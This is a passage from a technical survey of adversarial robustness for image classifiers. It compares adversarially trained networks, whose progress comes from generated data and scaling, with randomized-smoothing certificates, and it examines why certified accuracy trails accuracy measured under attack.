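The next advance came from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) added real unlabeled images and used an ordinary classifier to label them. The resulting network reached 59.53%, 6.5 points higher than TRADES, despite having fewer layers.

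In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 65.87% in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, another 6.3 points. About half of this gain came from changes to the training recipe, since they scored 62.76% with extra real images and the same architecture as Carmon and colleagues. One of these changes was weight averaging, which means testing a running average of the weights from successive training steps instead of the final weights. The other half came from moving to the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Without the extra images, the larger network scored only 57.14%, so the images added 8.7 points, more than the recipe and the larger network together.

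Adversarial training can use generated pictures in place of real ones from outside the dataset. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) used one million pictures from a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. WideResNet-70-16 trained with these pictures scored 64.20%, 7.1 points higher than Gowal and colleagues' version without extra data. Part of this gain may be due to a second change, pasting patches of one training picture into another. With real extra pictures, the model reached 66.56%, only 0.7 points above the previous record.

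With more and better generated pictures, models then scored higher than those trained with the real ones. Later in 2021, Gowal and colleagues raised the number of generated pictures to 100 million and scored 66.10%. Wang and colleagues, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), used half as many pictures from a newer diffusion model and scored 70.69%, 4.6 points higher with the same architecture. Clean accuracy also rose by 4.5 points.

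Wu and colleagues measured the effect of generated pictures by varying their share in the training data. They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. Trained only on CIFAR-10's pictures, it scored 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With 90% generated pictures, it scored 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. Training on generated pictures alone worked almost as well. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting, meaning that the network no longer fits the peculiarities of a small training set that it has seen thousands of times.

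The table lists these steps, with L2 scores where they exist. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack. The generated image counts are for the L-infinity runs.

| Work | Network | Extra pictures | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.1 / 44.0 | – |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.9 / 53.1 | – |
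| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.7 / 59.5 | – |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.3 / 57.1 | 90.9 / 74.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.1 / 65.9 | 94.7 / 80.5 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.5 / 64.2 | 92.4 / 80.4 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 92.2 / 66.6 | 95.7 / 82.3 |
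| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7 / 66.1 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3 / 70.7 | 95.5 / 85.0 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7 / 73.7 | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | generated | 95.8 / 75.0 | 97.0 / 86.1 |

The pattern is similar in L2. In 2020, extra real images raised WideResNet-70-16's score by 6.0 points over the version trained without extra data. With the generated images of Wang and colleagues, the gain over that same version reached 10.5 points.

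### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more of the same would solve the problem. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 and 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and A, α and β are fitted constants (unrelated to the A and β used above). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however large they become. B and E depend on the quality of the pictures, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures.

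The quality of the generated pictures changed how best to divide a larger computing budget between network size and number of pictures. With the worst pictures, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of the budget and the best number of pictures as only the 0.27 power. With one of the best generators, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, so the network and the dataset should grow at roughly similar rates. A network trained according to such rules beat Wang and colleagues' network by about a point, with a third of the size and the same amount of training computation. The largest model, trained on 300 million pictures with a larger budget, scored 73.71%, a gain of three points.

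The same formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the paper's best model. People in a study also failed to give the original label for about 10% of the attacked pictures, because the perturbation had changed what the picture appeared to show. If that is right, some of the remaining errors at 8/255 occur because the test's labels no longer match the pictures, and a perfect score is the wrong target. Both estimates are rough, since the first extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude of compute and the second rests on few observations. Both apply only to the L-infinity budget.

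Wu and colleagues' vision transformers have since raised the scores to 74.97% under L-infinity attacks and 86.06% under L2 attacks. For these models, training longer helped more than increasing size. With 2,000 passes over the training data, moving from the smaller transformer to the larger one added 0.9 points, and training the larger one for 10,000 passes added another 2.8.

### The leaders in 2026

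On 2 April 2026, the 94-layer network of Bartoldson and colleagues led the L-infinity list on RobustBench, with 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. It has roughly 365 million parameters, judging by the sizes they report for shallower networks of the same width. The leaderboard doesn't count the 300 million generated images used to train it as extra data. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, was second. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

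On 22 May 2026, the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues still led the model list of Croce and colleagues at the L2 budget of 0.5. It has 267 million parameters and reached 84.97% accuracy under attack and 95.54% clean accuracy. Neither list included the higher scores of Wu and colleagues.

The L2 figure is the natural value of A to compare with smoothing. Cohen and colleagues' best certified accuracy at the same radius was 43%, which would make the visible gap 42 points. But their classifiers date from 2019, when the best adversarially trained entry scored 69.24%, only 26 points higher. The other 16 points come from four years of improvements in data, scale and training recipes that the smoothed classifiers did not have.

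### The cost in clean accuracy

Leaderboards show how accurate a robust model is on unperturbed images, but not how accurate it could have been without the defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated the difference for 186 models from RobustBench by comparing each with the best undefended classifier for the dataset and, separately, with an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a counterpart of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

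| Benchmark | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Against the best undefended model | Against a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The last column better measures how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best undefended models often have newer architectures. It is imprecise, though, because about half of the matches use a substitute. For the nine L2 models with an exact match, the average drop is 4.04 points.

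These averages also include many old models, and the loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The L2 leader's clean accuracy of 95.54% is 0.2 points above its matched baseline, but that baseline, WideResNet-40-8, is a shallower network. A smaller network by Wang and colleagues can be compared with an undefended network of the same architecture. Its clean accuracy is 95.16%, less than one point below the undefended network's 96.0%. The true drop may be larger, because the undefended network was trained without generated images and would probably have improved with them. When trained for the L-infinity budget instead, the same architecture has a clean accuracy of 92.44%, about 3.6 points lower than the undefended network.

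## First explanation: the two scores measure different things

Suppose an adversarially trained network and a smoothed classifier had the same robust accuracy, say 65%. The network's accuracy under attack, A, would be at least 65%, and the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy, C, would be at most 65%, apart from sampling error. Unless both the attack and the proof were perfect, A − C would be positive and adversarial training would seem more robust. Because we should expect a positive gap even if adversarial training has no advantage, finding one is very weak evidence that it does.

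A negative gap would show which classifier is more robust, because a lower bound for one would exceed an upper bound for the other. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' smoothed classifiers have higher certified accuracies than Cohen and colleagues' earlier smoothed classifiers have under attack, so the newer classifiers are more robust.

If a leaderboard ranked classifiers by lower bounds on robust accuracy instead, smoothing would win, because nobody can verify networks as large as the adversarially trained leaders and there would be almost no bounds to report for them. That ranking would be as lopsided as the present comparison, which favors adversarial training.

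The two scores can differ widely for the same network. For one of Tjeng and colleagues' small MNIST networks, they were 23 points apart. That is more than half of the 42-point visible gap on CIFAR-10, although the MNIST certificates didn't come from smoothing.

### Why smoothed classifiers are not on the leaderboard

Adversarially trained networks lead RobustBench, but smoothing has not lost there, because it has never been allowed to compete. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

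- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. Some defences round the pixel values, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow.
- The forward pass, meaning the computation from picture to answer, is fully deterministic.
- The forward pass contains no optimisation loop, since computing gradients through one is very difficult or extremely expensive.

The second condition excludes smoothing, whose answers depend on randomly drawn noise. Croce and colleagues point out that a randomised classifier may give different answers for the same image, so robust accuracy has to be defined differently. Randomness also makes standard attacks much less effective by adding variance to the gradient estimates they use. Testers usually average the gradient over many random draws (expectation over transformations), but Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that this may not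 be enough. A randomised defence could therefore score high just because it obstructs the attack.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomisation can improve robustness and produce certificates, and that their conditions may bias the leaderboard. They promise to lift the conditions if a reliable standard test for the excluded defences appears. The rule remains in their later project description, whose list of models includes papers from September 2024. The RobustBench website says that defences breaking the conditions often only make gradient-based attacks harder, but it makes an exception for those with provable guarantees, such as the work of Cohen and colleagues. So the maintainers exclude smoothing because they lack a standard way to score it, not because they suspect its robustness is fake.

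Provably robust networks are eligible for the ranking if they are deterministic, and one of them, a verifiable five-layer network, is in 92nd place. But a proof does not improve a network's rank, because Croce and colleagues do not measure lower bounds.

A smoothed classifier that used the same noise every time would be deterministic, but it would fail the first condition. Almost any tiny change to the picture would leave the vote counts unchanged, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. Averaging the network's class probabilities instead of counting votes would restore the gradient. However, Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, so it would not cover a classifier that uses a fixed sample of noise.

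### Other differences in the scoring

RobustBench entries must classify every picture, while PREDICT and CERTIFY can abstain. Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues both count an abstention as an error. This doesn't lower certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, because CERTIFY abstains only when its formula would give a radius of zero or less.

Abstentions affect clean accuracy and the smoothed classifier's accuracy under attack, E, since forcing an abstention counts as a successful attack. Salman and colleagues found that accuracy under attack rises when PREDICT draws more samples, because it then abstains less often. Better base classifiers also reduce abstentions. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues' best classifier at radius 0.5 abstained on 3.3% of pictures during certification, compared with 15.2% for Cohen and colleagues' best.

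Another difference favours smoothing. Tables of certified accuracy often give the best result at each radius, and these results may come from different classifiers, whereas a RobustBench entry gives one network's score at one budget. The four ImageNet figures of Cohen and colleagues, from 49% at radius 0.5 down to 12% at radius 3.0, come from three classifiers with clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues chose the best result at each radius from a grid of 640 combinations of noise level, attack and other training settings.

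Comparing the defences only at radius 0.5 removes most of this advantage. Some remains because picking the best of many classifiers by test score raises C slightly. But published adversarially trained models have surely been through some selection too.

The ImageNet figures are also less precise. Cohen and colleagues certified every hundredth validation image, 500 in all, so a certified accuracy of 49% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points at 95% confidence. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which reduces the margin to about 1.4 points. It also ranks ImageNet models only under L-infinity attacks, so there is no L2 leaderboard score to compare with the 49%. On CIFAR-10, both evaluations use all 10,000 test images, and RobustBench has an L2 leaderboard.

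### Attacking a smoothed classifier

Attacking both defences and comparing A with E would remove the mismatch, but PGD needs a gradient and the majority vote doesn't provide one.

Salman and colleagues solved this with an attack called SmoothAdv. It replaces each vote with the class probabilities that the base classifier computes before choosing a class. Let F(z) be the probability it gives to the correct class on a noisy picture z, let ε be the Gaussian noise and let δ be the perturbation. SmoothAdv looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

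−log E[F(x + δ + ε)]

where E[·] here means the average over the noise. In words, it looks for the perturbation that most reduces the average probability of the correct class.

Cohen and colleagues had earlier used a similar formula with the logarithm inside the average:

E[−log F(x + δ + ε)]

Maximising the base classifier's average loss on noisy copies of the input finds a perturbation that fools it despite the noise. This is a different problem from finding a perturbation that changes the smoothed classifier's vote.

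An example with two classes shows why the order matters. Suppose one perturbation reduces F to one in a million on 30% of noisy copies and leaves it at 0.99 on the rest, while a second reduces F to 0.4 on every copy.

| | First perturbation | Second perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the correct class | 70% | 0% |
| Log inside the average | 4.15 | 0.92 |
| Log outside the average (SmoothAdv) | 0.37 | 0.92 |

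Only the second perturbation changes the smoothed classifier's answer. With the log inside the average, an attacker would choose the first, because a few extremely confident mistakes dominate the average loss. With the log outside, the attacker would choose the second.

The gradients differ in the same way. With the log inside, each noisy copy's gradient is divided by its own F, so the most weight goes to copies that the base classifier already gets wrong, where further changes gain the attack no votes. With the log outside, every copy has the same weight.

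The average over the noise has no exact formula, so SmoothAdv estimates it at each step from m noisy copies of the picture. With m = 1, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers than ordinary PGD against the base classifier. It improved as m grew, but Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain beyond 128. A 20-step attack with 128 copies requires 2,560 gradient computations per picture, while a PGD attack of the same length on an ordinary network requires 20.

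Salman and colleagues also tried an estimator that needs no gradients from the network. It multiplies each noise pattern by the network's output on the copy with that noise added, divides by σ² and averages the results. On average this gives the exact gradient of the smoothed score, even with hard votes. In practice the attack was weak, probably because the estimates varied too much from sample to sample. Croce and colleagues excluded randomised classifiers because of this kind of difficulty.

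The levelling-off at 128 copies means that better estimates of this particular gradient no longer help, not that SmoothAdv finds nearly all adversarial examples. The search can still stop at a local peak, and average probabilities only approximate votes. Salman and colleagues note that sharpening the probabilities would bring them closer to votes but make the optimisation harder, and they leave open whether the attack would improve. E is therefore an upper bound that future attacks may lower, and it has been tested less than A.

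### How far beyond the certificate attacks succeed

Cohen and colleagues compared certificates with attacks picture by picture, using an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 and certificates with a 1% chance of error. For each picture that the classifier labeled correctly and that had a certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial example beyond R. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of these pictures and within 2R for 53%.

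For those 53%, the true robust radius lies between R and 2R (apart from sampling error), so the certificate understates it by at most a factor of two. The other 47% either have a true radius larger than 2R or have adversarial examples within 2R that the attack didn't find.

The attack may have missed some adversarial examples. Cohen and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with 1,000 noisy copies per step, but they put the logarithm inside the average, which they acknowledged was not an attacker's true objective. Salman and colleagues later described attacks of this kind as ineffective. Each step was also only 0.1 long, so the perturbation could travel at most 2.0, barely enough to reach 2R for the pictures with the largest certificates. A better attack would probably have succeeded more often at both distances.

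The results still suggest that certified accuracy at a fixed radius leaves out many pictures whose labels known attacks can't change. This classifier labelled 67% of clean pictures correctly and certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, so 18% were labelled correctly but not certified at that radius. A picture with R = 0.33, for example, is uncertified at 0.5, which is 1.5 times its radius. If the 17% success rate applied to such pictures, the attack would fail on about five in six of them. Cohen and colleagues did not break down success rates by R, so this is only a rough guide.

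Smoothed classifiers look much more robust under black-box attacks, which use only a classifier's answers. In *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran three such attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack, SurFree and RayS, on 200 ImageNet pictures with up to 2,000 queries each. They smoothed an ordinary 50-layer network with σ = 0.05, which lowered accuracy by 3%, and with σ = 0.15, which lowered it by 12%. They also smoothed a version trained on noisy pictures with σ = 0.25, which lowered accuracy by about 12%. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as large as the certified radii.

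Cohen and colleagues' white-box attack, despite its weaknesses, succeeded within twice the certified radius on more than half of its pictures. The classifiers differ, but most of the factor of 30 probably comes from the attacker's inability to see the network, so it doesn't show that the certificates understate robustness by that much.

The effect of sample size supports this reading. Maho and colleagues found that all three attacks did worse when the classifier voted over fewer noisy copies. The number of copies doesn't change the ideal smoothed classifier, so the extra resistance can't come from a more distant decision boundary. All three attacks use binary search to find where the answer changes, and with few copies the answers near that point are largely random. SurFree and HopSkipJumpAttack depend most on locating the boundary accurately, and their performance dropped more than that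 of RayS.

Noise level had little effect on the results, although it is central to the certificate. The network trained on noise and smoothed with σ = 0.25 had larger certified radii than the ordinary network smoothed with σ = 0.15, but about the same accuracy and resistance to attack. Against RayS, it was less robust than the ordinary network without smoothing. Maho and colleagues conclude that a practical defence needs little noise and few samples, whereas large certificates need a lot of both. That advice is sound only against attackers who can't see the network. It also shows why Croce and colleagues were cautious, since a smoothed classifier could have ranked higher on a leaderboard based on black-box attacks by drawing fewer samples.

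### How far attack scores can fall

A better attack can lower a model's measured accuracy under attack but not its certified accuracy, unless sampling error made the certificate wrong, which is unlikely. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most heuristic defences had later failed against strong enough attackers, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 work on obfuscated gradients among other studies. A defence with obfuscated gradients hinders gradient-based attacks without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence being tested. Croce and colleagues cite a finding by Tramèr and colleagues that new adaptive attacks could still break many of these defences.

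A late 2020 version of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranked 45 CIFAR-10 defences at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Four of them scored below 2% under AutoAttack, although their clean accuracies were between 89% and 94%. Two of the four had appeared at major conferences.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. A network with an unusual activation function, k-winners-take-all, had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and its last component, the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered the score by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks had run. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the score fell to 7.40%. They then added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. At the time, this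 was the only model on the leaderboard to trigger it.

Standard adversarially trained networks have held up far better. The late-2020 leaderboard and the later model list share 24 L-infinity entries and eight L2 entries, and each entry has the same score on both, to the hundredth of a point. They include TRADES and the network of Carmon and colleagues, as well as the best L2 entry from 2019.

This stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a score changes only if someone submits a stronger attack, and few people may have tried to attack old networks. The entries that received more attention are more informative. For the top three L-infinity models in the paper by Croce and colleagues, the best other evaluation lowered AutoAttack's figure by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. Attackers have tested the network of Mądry and colleagues more than almost any other, and its score is about two points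 below the original claim.

Somewhat larger drops do occur. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported 58% for an adversarially trained network that scores 53.42% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered its AutoAttack score by about two points. Judging by these cases, the leading L2 model's 85% might be a few points too high. An error of 20 points would be much larger than any seen so far in a standard adversarially trained network on this list, although no proof rules it out.

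The looseness of attack scores can therefore explain only a small part of the 42-point gap. If comparing an upper bound with a lower bound explains much more of the gap, the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy must be well above its certified accuracy.

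## Second explanation: the certificate understates the smoothed classifier

A smoothed classifier can resist every perturbation within the budget on a picture and still not be certified at that budget, because the certified radius is too small. The certificate assumes the worst base classifier with the same vote, a half-space whose errors all lie in the direction the attacker moves the picture. A real network's errors on noisy copies lie in many directions, and an attacker can move the picture towards only some of them.

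### A ten-coordinate example

Suppose the base classifier returns class A when each of ten coordinates lies within 2σ of its value in the original input, and class B otherwise. Under Gaussian noise, each coordinate stays within 2σ with probability 0.9545, so p_A is 0.9545¹⁰, or 0.628. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.628), about 0.33σ.

If the input is shifted by tσ along one axis, that coordinate stays in range with probability Φ(2 − t) − Φ(−2 − t), and the other nine all stay in range with probability 0.9545⁹ = 0.658. The vote for A falls to one half when the first probability reaches 0.5/0.658 = 0.760, at t = 1.29. The true radius in this direction is therefore 1.29σ, almost four times the certified one.

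An attacker might do better by moving several coordinates at once, so the table gives the L2 distance needed when the shift is split equally among them.

| Coordinates shifted | Shift of each | L2 distance at which the vote flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29σ | 1.29σ |
| 2 | 0.95σ | 1.34σ |
| 5 | 0.62σ | 1.38σ |
| 10 | 0.44σ | 1.40σ |

Splitting the shift across coordinates makes the attack less efficient. Each additional unit of squared distance does more damage in a coordinate that has already moved further, so the best attack moves only one coordinate. Uneven splits fall between the extremes in the table, so the robust radius is 1.29σ.

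With σ = 0.5, the certificate is 0.16 and the true radius is 0.65, so the picture is robust at the L2 budget of 0.5 but doesn't count towards certified accuracy, C.

The certificate is so low because it assumes the worst case, a half-space in which the 37% of noisy copies labelled B all lie beyond a single boundary. In this example, they are spread around all 20 sides of a ten-dimensional box. A shift along one axis moves the cloud closer to one side and further from the opposite side, while its distance from the other 18 stays the same.

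A factor of four is probably unusual for real networks, since Cohen and colleagues' attack succeeded within twice the certified radius on more than half of their ImageNet images. But the example shows that a better certificate would need information about where the errors are as well as how many there are.

In this example, the certificate understates the radius only because it ignores the network's structure. In practice, CERTIFY also reduces the certified radius by replacing p_B with 1 − p_A and by using a lower confidence bound for p_A. Different methods address each of these three causes.

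### Measuring the slope of the vote

The easiest extra information to obtain is the gradient of p_A, which measures how quickly the vote changes as the input moves. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) and *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) independently derive the same L2 certificate from p_A and this gradient. For a given p_A, a half-space produces the largest possible gradient. If the measured gradient is smaller, the base classifier can't be a half-space, and the worst remaining possibility is a slab, in which class A lies between two parallel boundaries with errors on both sides.

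When the gradient is zero, the two boundaries are equally far from the input. Let c = Φ⁻¹((1 + p_A)/2). The certified radius is then rσ, where r solves

Φ(c − r) − Φ(−c − r) = 1/2

The ten-coordinate example has a zero gradient because the box is symmetric around the input. Its p_A of 0.628 gives c = 0.89 and r = 0.77. Knowing the gradient therefore raises the certificate from 0.33σ to 0.77σ, a little under half of the way to the true 1.29σ. The vote and gradient alone can't certify a larger radius, because a slab with the same values would change its answer at 0.77σ. Levine and colleagues point out that the gradient can be zero even if the errors only balance on two opposite sides of the input and don't surround it evenly.

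The gain is smaller when the top class has a larger share of the vote. With p_A = 97.7%, a zero gradient raises the certified radius only from 2σ to 2.28σ. At the L2 budget of 0.5, a zero gradient lowers the vote share needed for certification from 97.7% to 95.4% with σ = 0.25, and from 84.1% to about 70.7% with σ = 0.5.

These figures limit how much the method could raise the certified accuracy of the 2019 classifiers. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5. A vote share of 70.7% corresponds to an ordinary certified radius of 0.27, and interpolating between their published accuracies suggests that about 54% of pictures reach that radius. Using the gradient could therefore add at most about 11 points, and only if the gradient were exactly zero for every picture and known without error.

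Actual gains have been much smaller. Levine and colleagues describe the maximum benefit as relatively small and treat this as a fundamental negative result because their bound is tight. They also tested the bound on the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional dataset in which two classes spiral around each other. The classes' ordinary certified regions already nearly touched in many places, leaving little room for improvement except near the middle of a class.

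Estimating the gradient is also difficult because their estimator needs a number of samples proportional to the number of pixel values. They used 100 million samples for experiments on MNIST pictures shrunk to 49 pixels. To avoid this, they drew the noise differently, which gives similar information without requiring more samples for larger pictures. The improvement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was marginal.

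Mohapatra and colleagues found an estimator whose required number of samples grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values. They report significant improvements for L1 perturbations and for L2 perturbations confined to one colour channel, but smaller ones for general L2 perturbations. The difference comes from the shape of the certified region, which extends furthest in the direction in which the vote for A rises and least in the opposite direction. An L2 radius has to hold in every direction, so the region's shortest extent determines it.

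Neither method assumes anything about the network, and with confidence bounds on the gradient, the guarantee still holds for each picture.

Higher derivatives would tighten the certificate further. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that a Gaussian-smoothed classifier's class probabilities equal their Taylor series everywhere. Knowing every derivative at one image would therefore give the exact region in which the top class keeps more than half of the vote. Such a perfect certificate is possible in principle, but nobody can estimate all those derivatives from a realistic number of samples.

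### Sampling from a second distribution

Another way to locate the errors is to sample the base classifier with different noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposed a theoretical framework, developed first for uniform noise, in which the noise used to gather information can differ from the noise that defines the smoothed classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) turned a similar idea into a working procedure. The procedure measures the vote for A under the smoothing noise and again under a second distribution, often the same noise restricted to a ball around the picture. The certificate holds for the worst base classifier that agrees with both votes.

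The two votes can be enough to recover the exact radius. In the ten-coordinate example, suppose the second distribution is the Gaussian noise restricted to the box. The base classifier returns A on every sample from it, so class A fills the box. The box contains 62.8% of the original noise, which equals p_A, so class A can't extend beyond it. This determines the decision region, apart from differences too small to matter, and raises the certificate to 1.29σ. Li and colleagues prove that a second distribution that recovers the exact radius exists for any base classifier with two classes.

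Choosing it well requires knowing the decision region beforehand. A ball of radius 2σ, for example, is a poor choice. It fits inside the box, but only about 5% of the noisy copies fall in the ball, so knowing that those copies are all labelled A barely changes the certificate.

For realistic networks, Li and colleagues rely on a weaker condition they call concentration, which requires the base classifier to make no errors on a fixed share of the noisy copies, those nearest to the picture. With a version of Gaussian noise that puts more weight near the centre, they prove a certified radius of at least 0.02σ√d for large enough d, where d is the number of pixel values. If d is large enough in these datasets, the bound is about 1.1σ for CIFAR-10 and 7.8σ for ImageNet. Under the same condition, the vote alone gives a radius that doesn't grow with d.

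The certificate doesn't depend on concentration. The procedure measures the second vote and allows for sampling error, so the guarantee for each picture holds even if the concentration condition fails, though the certified radius is then no longer guaranteed to grow with d. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, double sampling certified consistently larger radii than the standard method with 100,000 samples, and the advantage grew with more samples. Some of this work uses the modified noise, which defines a different smoothed classifier. Measuring how much double sampling narrows E − C, the uncertainty about a classifier's robust accuracy, therefore requires comparing certificates for the same noise.

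### Assuming that the network changes gradually

In the worst case, the base classifier's output also jumps from A to B at the half-space's boundary, while a real network's class probabilities change over some distance. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) argues that the certificate ignores this gradual change, which partly explains why smoothed classifiers do better under attack than their certificates suggest.

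Their certificate assumes that the network's class probabilities are L-Lipschitz, so they change by at most L per unit of L2 distance. The worst case is then a ramp of width 1/L instead of a sudden jump. With a ramp, the average changes more slowly as the noise cloud moves, so the certified radius is larger. The certificate applies to a classifier that averages class probabilities rather than hard votes, which jump and so have no finite L.

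The gain depends on the ramp's width relative to the noise. Delattre and colleagues give an example with L = 4 and σ = 0.12, where the ramp is about twice as wide as σ. For a nearly even vote, their formula gives a radius about 18% larger. When the ramp is much narrower than the noise, the relative gain is about 1/(24L²σ²).

The second case applies to the classifiers behind the 43% figure. Delattre and colleagues estimated L at 25 for a 110-layer network trained with noise of 0.25, and at 19 for one trained with noise of 0.5. Using these values in the certificate at the same noise levels would increase the radius by about 0.1% or less. Even for their specially designed Lipschitz network, whose estimated L was 7.9 after training with noise of 0.25, the gain would be about 1%.

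These estimates are also not valid upper bounds on L. They come from a search for steep places within 0.15 of the picture, and the search could have missed steeper ones. The theorem requires the bound to hold wherever the noise lands, and on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12, a typical noisy copy lies about 6.7 from the original. The standard safe bound is the product of the constants of all the layers, which is about 3 trillion for the 110-layer network trained with noise of 0.25, and with that value the improvement disappears.

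Delattre and colleagues therefore call their result an approximation that helps explain the gap, and it no longer guarantees robustness for each picture. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the adjustment brought the certified accuracy curve closer to accuracy under a PGD attack. But the attack did not target the smoothed classifier, and they acknowledge that it probably overstated robustness. The experiment also used σ = 0.12, where the adjustment matters most. So gradual change in the network may explain part of E − C at very low noise, but by their own estimates it is a poor explanation at the noise levels that do best at a radius of 0.5.

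### Counting rivals separately

Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A doesn't change the certified radius when there are only two classes, but can shrink it a lot when the errors are divided among many. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the top class has 75% of the vote. CERTIFY's formula gives a radius of 0.34. If no other class has more than 9%, the original theorem, which uses both probabilities, gives slightly more than 0.5. The theorem can also certify a class with less than half of the vote, where CERTIFY abstains.

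Using p_B requires estimating more than one probability from the same samples, and any of the estimates could be wrong. The usual safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted failure probability, α, among the classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each class is allowed a failure probability of one in a million. Delattre and colleagues show with a counterexample that dividing α by only two, as earlier work did, gives incorrect confidence bounds.

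They reduce the number of bounds by grouping the classes:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies and count the votes. Give the top class and the runner-up a bucket each, and put all the other classes in one shared bucket.
2. While the shared bucket has more votes than the runner-up, move its largest class into a bucket of its own.
3. Draw a fresh batch (10,000 in their experiments). Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other bucket, dividing α by the number of buckets.
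4. Use the largest upper bound as p_B. This is safe because no class in the shared bucket can have a higher probability than the whole bucket.

The procedure typically ended with an effective number of classes between three and five. It adds no assumption about the network, and the guarantee for each image still has the chosen failure probability.

Suppose the top class gets 80% of 10,000 votes. With α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 78.7% if only one bound is needed, about 78.0% after dividing α by 1,000, and 78.6% after dividing it by four. Grouping reverses nearly all of the reduction caused by the correction, but that reduction is less than one percentage point of the vote.

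The larger potential gain comes from a smaller p_B. Delattre and colleagues found that this helps mainly when the noise is high and the votes are spread widely. At low noise, CERTIFY's simpler bound was better, and grouping closely matched it. The gains were slightly larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. These results agree with Cohen and colleagues' observation that 1 − p_A is usually close to p_B. Delattre and colleagues conclude that better confidence intervals don't fully explain the gap.

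Collecting more samples would help even less at this budget. Based on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures for σ = 0.5, even knowing p_A exactly would add less than half a percentage point of certified accuracy.

### Proposals from 2026

Three papers from 2026 change what the method samples or the guarantee it gives. One reports certified accuracies that would close most of the gap if they were valid for the smoothed classifier.

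In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the network with a linear approximation around the picture, so they don't have to run the network on noisy copies. They work out how the noise would spread the output scores and fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. They then draw samples from this distribution, count how often A has the highest probability, and put the result into the usual formula. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they report a certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5 with a network trained without noise. For standard smoothing, they report 0.8% without noise training and 41.4% with it.

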